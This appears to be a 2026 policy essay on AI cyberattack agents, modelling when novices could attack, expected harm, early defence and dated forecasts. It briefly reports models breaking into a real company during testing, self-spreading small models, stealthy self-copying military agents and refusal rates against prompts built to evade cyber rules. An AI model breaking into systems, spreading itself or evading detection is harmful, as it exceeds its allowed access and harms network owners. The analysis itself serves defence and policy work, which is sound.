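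Twenty hackers working 160 hours a month for four months put in 12,800 hours. That is 640 times the 20 hours that AISI estimates an expert needs for The Last Ones, its 32-step range. Difficulty doesn't rise in proportion to hours, since a team divides the work and an agent could run copies of itself in parallel. But no published range requires anything like months of hidden activity, so success on today's ranges is weak evidence of how near a HACCA is. Just Security estimated, before Astra, that one could be technically feasible before the end of the decade.

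The $1 million figure refers to the human operation that the agent would match. A government might spend billions developing a HACCA that a thief could then copy for almost nothing. Ee and colleagues expect such agents to lower the barrier to sophisticated operations and to spread to criminals, but they treat these effects as consequences of crossing the threshold, not as part of its definition.

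### What the definitions leave out

OpenAI's cyber levels have the same gap. They describe what a model can do but do not specify a user, budget or amount of help. Its High level for biology does specify a user and a baseline. The model must give meaningful help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021.

Because of this gap, a model that is never released can be Critical without lowering the barrier. Safeguards have a similar effect after release because they make the ability harder to access. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prompts designed to get around the company's rules on cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

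The barrier can also fall without any model crossing a threshold. ARTEX contains no model, so its publication could not have triggered any developer's threshold. A developer tracking only its own models' test scores would have missed the release, which was probably one of the year's larger changes in who can carry out cyberattacks.

### A threshold for the barrier

A threshold for the barrier has to fix every term that the existing ones leave open. Here is a possible version:

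*A person without security training, spending no more than $100 on an open-weight model, succeeds at least half the time in taking administrator control of a practice company network that would take an expert 16 hours and has staff watching for intruders.*

In the notation used at the start, this means fixing one combination of skill, money, time and model access and finding the date on which it enters the set S(T, p, t). A real version would also fix the working time, say at two weeks. A simple model can estimate that date and show how much the estimate depends on each term.

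Suppose a share u of untrained people manage to get the agent working, and a share v of attacks that would otherwise succeed get past the defenders. For an overall success rate of p, the agent itself must succeed with probability

x = p / (u × v).

If the agent's success follows the S-shaped curve used for time horizons, with β = 1, it needs a 50 percent horizon of E × x/(1 − x), where E is the expert's time for the task. Let H be the frontier horizon today, D the months it takes to double, and L the months by which open-weight models trail. The ability is then available after

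t = D × log₂[(E/H) × x/(1 − x)] + L months.

The budget sets a date of its own, when a run becomes cheap enough. The threshold is crossed on whichever date comes later.

For D, take AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months, and for L take 6 months, which is within its range for open-weight models. The other numbers are invented. The frontier horizon starts at 4 hours, 80 percent of novices get the agent working, and 75 percent of otherwise successful attacks get past the defenders. A run costs $400 at first, and the price halves every six months. Changing one term at a time gives these dates:

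| Change to the definition | Months until crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| The task takes an expert 4 hours instead of 16 | 17 |
| A trained user, who always gets the agent working | 20 |
| A closed model without safeguards instead of an open-weight one | 20 |
| No defenders | 19 |
| A budget of $10 instead of $100 | 32 |
| A required success rate of 10 percent instead of 50 | 12 |
| A required success rate of 60 percent instead of 50 | Never |

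The last row follows from the assumptions. If only 80 percent of novices can start the agent and defenders stop a quarter of the attacks, even a perfect agent succeeds just 60 percent of the time. An easier installer or a less effective security team would raise that limit, but a better model would not.

With a required rate of 10 percent, the ability condition would be met after four or five months, but a run would still cost more than $100 until month 12. Cheaper tokens would therefore bring the threshold date forward. They would not change the date under the original definition, where ability is the last condition to be met.

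I wouldn't use this model to forecast a real date, because it assumes a steady trend, which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both broke, and it treats the user, the agent and the defenders as independent. But it shows why two careful people can agree about everything the technology can do and still disagree by more than a year about when novices will be able to attack.

Nobody has published a test of all six terms together. RAND's re-test used less than $20 of model time, but researchers ran it themselves, with a closed model and no defenders. In a direct test, 30 people without security training could each get $100 for model use and a free choice of public harnesses on an isolated network. At least 21 successes would show that the 50 percent threshold had been passed, and 9 or fewer would rule it out. Model use would cost at most $3,000, so most of the expense would be recruiting participants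 and staffing the defence.

### False alarms and late ones

OpenAI's experience gives some idea of the burden a false alarm can impose. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some of the company's training and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors. These measures were partly a response to the Hugging Face breach, not only to Astra's possible Critical status. OpenAI also warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including defensive security. If Astra had turned out to be well below Critical, most of this would have brought little benefit.

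The harm from a threshold that triggers too late is harder to estimate, but the Hugging Face breach is a good example. The models involved broke into a real company even though OpenAI had not designated them as Critical. At the time, OpenAI did not monitor every training and test run in which models used tools.

A simple rule helps to balance these costs. Let P be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, K the harm if it does and nobody responds, f the fraction of that harm a response would prevent, and c what the response costs. Responding is worthwhile if

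P × f × K > c.

Suppose K is $1 billion. Extra monitoring that costs $5 million and prevents 30 percent of the harm is worth it if P is above about 1.7 percent. Restricting the model to vetted customers, which costs $50 million and prevents a further 40 percent, is worth it if P is above 12.5 percent. Halting development, which costs $250 million and prevents the last 30 percent, is worth it only if P is above 83 percent. These figures are invented, but a stronger response should require a much higher P whenever it costs much more for each dollar of harm it prevents.

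A good argument for graded bands is that they let a developer match its response to the strength of the evidence. With a single threshold, the developer must tie one response to it. If that response is burdensome, the developer has a reason to wait for proof that the threshold has been crossed and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favor. With bands, it can begin monitoring when a crossing has not been ruled out and halt only when one has been shown. OpenAI did roughly this in August, although its written framework has only two levels.

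Bands have their own drawbacks, since each added boundary can be disputed and a developer can move through several small steps without ever stopping. A single line is also easier for outsiders to enforce. Competition makes both bands and single lines harder to maintain. On 30 November OpenAI called for industry-wide limits, each with required safeguards, and cited the competitive harm from its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Its proposed first threshold concerns whether developers can reliably monitor a model, so it wouldn't detect a fall in the barrier to attack. The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them.

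The case for bands is stronger still for the barrier itself, because no developer can respond to a crossing by delaying a release. By the time an open-weight model and a free harness are enough to build an attack agent, people will already have downloaded both. Defenders have to respond instead, and they need time to replace old systems and hire people to monitor the rest. An early band could test whether a trained user can build an agent that succeeds on an unmonitored network, and a later band could test whether a novice can build one that succeeds on a monitored network. In the invented example, the early band is crossed after about 15 months and the later one after about 26. A false alarm at the early band would mostly lead companies to patch neglected servers sooner than necessary.

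## Weighing small harm now against a rising trend

Confirmed harm from attack agents is still small compared with the harm from ordinary cybercrime, but the agents have improved quickly. How much weight to give each fact depends on how the agents' ability translates into damage. In 2025, two groups of researchers set out ways to model this.

### Four factors

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying four numbers:

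expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Their worked example covers ransomware gangs of about ten people who get into small and medium businesses through flaws in web applications, then steal and encrypt the data. Without AI, they assume 10 such gangs, 200 attempts per gang each year, a 6.4 percent chance of success and $0.8 million in damage each time:

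10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Because the four factors multiply, harm would roughly double if each rose by 19 percent. A lower technical barrier most directly increases the number of attackers, since people who lacked the skill can now carry out attacks. Agents also let each attacker make more attempts and may raise the chance of success. Damage per success grows if attackers can attack larger victims.

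New attackers may add less harm than you would expect from their number. Suppose a free harness brings in 20 gangs of beginners who make 50 attempts each and succeed 1 percent of the time. The number of gangs triples from 10 to 30, but successful attacks rise only from 128 to 138 a year. If the original ten gangs used the same harness to make 50 percent more attempts, they would add 64 successful attacks. The barrier can therefore fall a long way without much effect on losses, and losses can rise because of attackers who were already capable without the harness.

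### From test scores to dollars

Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to a state agency that steals missile designs. They first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from data two or three years old. Then they asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular test task and every easier one. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 CTF challenges) and BountyBench (real vulnerabilities that people had reported for a reward).

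For each factor and task, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The researchers fitted a distribution to each answer and drew from these distributions many times to get a range for total harm.

Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, and they covered only the ransomware scenario above, which already required 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security specialists. On the ransomware scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The experts expected much larger increases in total harm than Claude did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

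With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. It rose further with an AI that solved every benchmark task. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. There was also little evidence in the model that AI would let ransomware gangs move from small companies to large ones, though there was slight evidence of a similar shift in attacks on power networks.

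In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce harm. Claude's explanations mention that current tools might mislead or slow down an expert team. But part of the drop is probably an artefact. For quantities, the researchers calculate the mean as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

With a most likely value of 10, a range from 1 to 60 gives a mean of 16.8, while a range from 5 to 15 gives a mean of 10. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which in this example can cut expected harm by 40 percent even though the best guess stays the same.

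The link between benchmark scores and attacks is also rough. On BountyBench, the best agent at the time solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113 and treated the agent as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105, even though it had solved three harder ones.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond, and both assumptions raise the estimates. But the estimates also predate large improvements in models since October 2025, which makes them lower than they would be with current models. The study is most useful for showing where experts disagree and by how much. For instance, Claude's most likely value for the number of ransomware gangs with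 the AI of the time was 12, but the range covering 90 percent of its estimates was 4 to 58.

The study found that the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any scenario, because the estimators thought that extra attempts would attract the police and require more infrastructure. That result already looks doubtful. A year later, a single ARTEX controller run by Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, as many attempts as Murray and colleagues attribute to a ransomware gang in a whole year. The comparison is loose, since state-backed spies have less to fear from the police than criminals do, but it suggests that a revised model should let the number of attempts per attacker grow much faster.

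### Skill or organisation

The experts' most useful disagreement was about whether a lack of skill keeps people out of ransomware. Some thought the hardest part of joining the business isn't technical. Most gangs are affiliates, which rent their ransomware from a larger group and share the proceeds. LockBit, one of those larger groups, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, which AI doesn't supply. Nor does AI supply the reputation that a gang working alone needs, because victims have little reason to pay a gang they don't recognise as a credible threat.

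Other experts expected new gangs to operate without affiliation, for example by reusing old ransomware whose code is public, especially in countries with weak policing. Some thought existing gangs switching to this kind of attack would cause the increase. Claude's simulated specialists were similarly divided. At the highest level of AI ability, their assessments ranged from a modest effect on groups that were already nearly capable to a complete change in who can attempt an attack.

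The cases from 2026 partly support both sides. The attacker who stole data from South Korean banks was probably one person, which suggests that a serious theft no longer requires an organisation of ten. But this attacker asked Claude for help finding places to sell the data, so the theft seems to have been easier than the sale. Researchers could test this by asking people who had just broken into a practice network to plan the rest of the crime, and having investigators judge how far each plan would have got.

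The effect of a lower technical barrier depends on whether attackers are limited by skill or by organisation. If skill is the limit, each improvement in free harnesses brings in more attackers. If organisation is the limit, each improvement mostly helps existing gangs, and the police can still reduce harm by going after the few groups the others depend on. One expert in the study pointed out that the top eight sellers of access to hacked networks account for 80 percent of all listings.

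### The costliest step

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger of advanced AI is a sudden drop in the cost to attackers of stages that used to be slow, expensive or out of reach. They compare their approach to tracking inflation, in that researchers would measure the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks again for each new model.

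The researchers examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, and picked seven representative kinds of attack. For each kind, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, labour or knowledge, or are hardest to repeat on a large scale. They then wrote 50 new challenges that cover the stages of an attack.

A stage's share of the total cost limits how much AI can save there. In an invented example, an attack costs $60,000 for finding a flaw, $30,000 for moving through the network and $10,000 for turning the result into money. If AI cuts the cost of finding the flaw by 90 percent, the total falls from $100,000 to $46,000. The same cut to the last stage would save only $9,000. After the first saving, moving through the network makes up about two thirds of the remaining cost, so it becomes the bottleneck and researchers need to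 shift their testing. DeepMind's old threshold of a tenfold drop in cost would be hard to reach in this example, because even if the first two stages became free, the last would still cost $10,000, exactly a tenth of the original total.

Unlike costs, the chances of success at each step of an attack multiply. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, the least reliable technical step is running malicious code on the victim's machine, which works half the time. If AI made that step certain and changed nothing else, the chance of completing the attack would only double, from 6.4 to 12.8 percent. A large increase in overall success requires improving several steps.

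DeepMind tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of the 50 challenges and none of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor help much with a serious one. That result is long out of date, but their criticism of other tests has held up better. They found that evaluators paid most attention to exploiting vulnerabilities and too little to avoiding detection, hiding code and keeping access to a network. For example, AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, still has nobody watching for intruders.

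### The argument for acting early

People who want a response before the losses mount rely on three premises: attack agents are becoming more capable, attackers adopt new capabilities after a delay, and defences take time to put in place. If all three hold, anyone who waits for serious harm before starting work on defences will have them only after the harm has grown further.

A simple model shows how much further. Let harm double every d months, and let L be the months between the decision to act and working defences. By the time they work, harm has grown by a factor of

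2^(L/d).

Suppose harm is running at $100 million a year when a government decides to act. If harm doubles every six months and defences take a year to build, harm will have reached $400 million a year by the time they are ready. Victims will have lost about $216 million during that year, compared with $100 million if harm had stayed level. To have defences ready when harm reached $100 million a year, the government would have had to start when it was $25 million a year.

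| Months until defences work | Harm doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 12 | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |

The 18-month row is more realistic for anyone who relies on annual loss figures, because harm can take half a year or more to appear in them. Waiting is reasonable if a defence takes three months, because even the fast growth in the table adds only about 40 percent in that time.

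### How well the premises hold

The evidence for rising ability is strong, but ability and harm needn't grow at the same rate. AISI estimated in February that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. The number of exploited vulnerabilities, the field measure with the best monthly record, rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. The midpoints of those periods are ten months apart, so the doubling time is about 13 months. That count is an imperfect measure of harm from AI, but as a rough guide it suggests harm would nearly double during a year of preparation, not quadruple.

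Attackers have adopted some tools within weeks. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and Mandiant was finding it in real intrusions by late August. More general adoption took longer. In November 2025, Google described malware that queries a language model while it runs as "still nascent". Google first reported attackers handing whole stages of an intrusion to agents a year later.

Developers can lengthen the delay when attackers depend on a hosted model. Help Net Security describes a Chinese-linked spying group that used Gemini to design its own attack framework. Google disabled the group's accounts while the group was still trying to build the framework. During a campaign against American medical facilities, another Chinese-linked group avoided that problem by running its own model inside cloud systems it had broken into, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

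Most of these early adopters are established groups. Google's account did not name the operator of the six-hour campaign to steal login details, but SecurityWeek attributes it to TeamPCP, which has also poisoned open-source software packages, according to ITPro. If SecurityWeek is right, this campaign also shows a practised group working faster and is little evidence about beginners. The adoption premise is therefore well supported for existing attackers but much less so for new ones.

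Some defences take much longer than others to put in place. Google wrote detection rules for ARTEX within months of its release. When the Mirai botnet spread in 2016, internet providers notified customers whose devices were infected and then limited them to a short list of safe websites, which Engadget reports worked very well. A more lasting fix is to ban manufacturers from selling devices with easily guessed passwords, but the UK's ban took effect only in 2024, eight years after Mirai. The argument for acting early is strong for slow measures like this ban and weak for detection rules.

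An unstated fourth premise is that early action works and does less harm than it prevents. Acting on a false alarm has downsides, as OpenAI's pauses showed, but they are small for work that companies have to do eventually, such as replacing old servers.

### Stealth and cashing out

Sceptics can point out that breaking in is only part of a crime, because an attacker also has to stay hidden long enough and then make money. Current agents are noisy. In Infosecurity Magazine, Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam says monitoring can flag unfamiliar tools, unusual access to data and sudden changes in activity even when the attacker has a valid password.

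Google expects agents to become stealthier as models and harnesses improve, but gives no date. There is already demand for such agents. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* describes a programme to develop agents that move quietly through a network, copy themselves to nearby devices and erase themselves, ideally before the victim notices. Nobody outside the programme knows whether it has produced a working tool. If a large military buyer still has to ask contractors for such agents, ordinary criminals probably can't build them yet.

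Attackers' difficulty in getting paid protects victims less than it seems to. Murray and colleagues assume that only 30 percent of ransomware victims pay. Averaged over all successful attacks, the ransom is $165,000 and recovery costs $650,000, so about four fifths of the damage occurs whether or not the attacker makes any money. Falling payments would eventually drive some gangs out of business, but perhaps not quickly. On these figures, a gang member brings in about $210,000 a year before costs. If payments fell by three quarters, the member would still bring in more than the $30,000 that the study assumes a security professional earns in Russia. Attackers whose aim is spying or sabotage don't need their victims to pay.

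### Defenders have the same tools

Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, say that attackers have long had the advantage and that AI could tip the balance completely, because it turns "rare expertise into commodity capabilities". But they also expect AI to help many more people find and fix flaws. In a DARPA contest in August 2025, seven teams' AI systems found 54 planted or unknown flaws in four hours of computing time.

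In their most hopeful scenario, organisations would find and fix flaws in the software they run without waiting for the vendor. The three call all of this speculation, and note that a customer who changes someone else's software may break it or end up liable for the result. As a precedent, they cite reverse engineering, which was slow manual work until tools such as IDA Pro opened it to many more people, including defenders.

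The difficulty for defenders is that finding a flaw and removing it from every machine are separate jobs, and AI has sped up the first far more. A published fix even helps attackers, as exploit_agent showed. The dangerous period for a known flaw is

days exposed = days until the fix is installed − days until a working exploit exists.

Suppose a company installs fixes after 35 days and attackers need 30 days to write an exploit. The company is exposed for 5 days. If agents cut the attackers' time to 4 days, the exposure grows to 31 days, about six times as long, without any new flaws. If AI then helps the company install fixes in half the time, it is still exposed for 13.5 days. It would have to install fixes within 9 days to bring its exposure back to 5 days.

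Google's John Hultquist concludes that defenders "will have to embrace agentic defence", Hindustan Times reports. Google sells such a product, but the calculation above supports him on speed. It also supports cheaper measures, such as switching off neglected servers, because a server that is off has no exposure however fast attackers become.

### Curves that flatten

Doubling every six months can't continue forever. At that rate, the $102 million a year from the ransomware scenario would pass $100 billion within five years. The individual factors have limits too. A success rate of 6.4 percent can double fewer than four times before it reaches 100 percent, and the supply of people willing to commit serious crimes is finite.

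Damage per successful attack can also fall. Murray and colleagues cite surveys by the security company Sophos in which the average ransom payment dropped from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, after rising by a factor of 2.6 the year before. An analyst who had extrapolated from that rise would have greatly overestimated the 2025 average.

These are good reasons to distrust any forecast for 2030, but they do less to weaken the argument for early action, which depends only on growth continuing until defences are ready. Someone who expects the curve to flatten within a year has to explain which factor will stop growing and why. The chance of success on well-defended networks could plausibly stop rising, but the number of attempts is much less likely to, since agents have made attempts take so little effort.

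### Earlier toolkits

Attack tools have become easier to use before. Metasploit, a free framework first released in 2003, packages exploits so that a tester can choose one and run it without writing code. Criminals later rented out exploit kits, which attacked the browsers of people who visited a hacked website. Affiliate schemes did the same for ransomware, with the operator typically taking about 20 percent of the ransom. The internet still works, although people could have warned each time that amateurs would now be able to attack anyone.

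It is difficult to say how much harm these tools added because nobody can observe the years after 2003 without Metasploit. The harm added by AI is difficult to estimate for the same reason. But the history isn't very reassuring. The internet kept working after the barrier fell, but there is also a large criminal industry. Ransomware victims paid $813 million in 2024, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, and much of that went through affiliate schemes.

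Exploit kits, by contrast, lost ground. A 2020 article in Murray and colleagues' bibliography describes them in its title as "in decline", though still powerful. They had relied heavily on browser add-ons such as Flash, which browser makers gradually removed. Defenders can therefore take away most of a toolkit's value when it depends on one kind of weakness. An agent is harder to defeat this way because it can look for a different weakness when one is gone. For an unskilled operator, the main difference from the older tools is that ARTEX and similar frameworks adjust their tactics based on the target's responses, whereas Metasploit's user has to work out which exploit suits the target and what to do when it fails.

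The affiliate schemes also support the view of experts who think organisation matters more than skill. Once criminals could rent ransomware, admission to a scheme and a reputation for keeping promises became the scarce things. Something similar may happen with agents.

### Forecasts with dates

Several people and organisations have said when they expect more dangerous agents:

| Forecaster | What they expect | When | What would confirm it |
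|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Small models able to spread themselves | End of 2026 | A model of 30 billion parameters or fewer completes the test on eight simulated devices |
| Google | Sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks | Mid-February to mid-May 2027 | Logs of a real intrusion, from first access to theft or encryption, with no human command after the start |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet | March to September 2027 | No agreed test |
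| Chris Canal, EquiStamp | Self-spreading small models become a real worry | Summer 2027 | A small model spreads across household devices that have ordinary protection |
| Peter Haigh, NCSC | Open-weight models about as able as those that solved Zero Energy | During 2027 | An open-weight model solves Zero Energy |
| Just Security | An agent that matches a top hacking team over months | End of the decade | An agent stays hidden on a monitored network for months and reaches its goal |

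Only Google's forecast is about attacks. The others are about what agents will be able to do, so they could all come true without any increase in losses. None of the forecasts includes a probability, which makes them hard to score afterwards. A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the kind of attack Google predicted doesn't occur, its penalty is 0.81 if it meant 90 percent and 0.30 if it meant 55 percent.

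Google has the longest record. *Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025) presented Google's predictions for 2026 as extensions of trends that its security staff could already see. The company expected attackers to move from experimental to routine use of AI and to automate attacks from start to finish, according to Campus Technology's *Google Cloud Report* (2025). These predictions got the direction right but were vague enough to fit many different outcomes. The new forecast is better because it has a deadline, although "sophisticated" is open to interpretation. Confirmation from another firm would be worth more than Google's own, because Google sells protection against these attacks and, as the owner of Mandiant, may well be the company that announces whether the forecast came true.

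Anthropic filed to go public soon after it published its work on small models, and Engadget raises the possibility that the research was marketing. Canal thinks it more likely that AI companies worry about each other's recklessness. Anthropic also has a less obvious commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models and its warning concerns models that people can download from its competitors. However, its prediction is specific, and outsiders will be able to check it with the same kind of test within weeks of the deadline.

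The September warning from Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is the most alarming of the six. It is also the hardest to check, because "taking over the entire internet" could mean anything from a very large botnet to control of the networks everyone else depends on. A partial test would be whether agents had spread through many unrelated networks faster than the networks' owners could remove them.

Canal's evaluation business also benefits from concern about AI models. He told Engadget that Anthropic's date was "maybe a little earlier" than his own and that its staff may know things he doesn't. The two dates agree to within a year, but Canal had read Anthropic's forecast before he gave his own. Haigh has no product to sell, though an agency responsible for national defence may prefer to warn too early. Neither he nor Canal seems to have published earlier forecasts on this subject that anyone could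 score.

Murray and colleagues' panel comes closest to being an independent group of experts. Its members estimated the harm that would follow if AI reached a certain level, but not when AI would reach it. Combining their answers with a forecast of benchmark scores would produce a dated estimate of losses, which none of the forecasts in the table provides.

The first four forecasts are all for dates within about a year of when they were made. A company that needs a year to replace its old systems could not have finished before most of those dates, even if it had started the day it read the forecast. It would have had to act on earlier, less certain evidence, such as the cyber range results of April 2026. Companies that only need to install missing patches or have someone watch the network at night can still do so in time.
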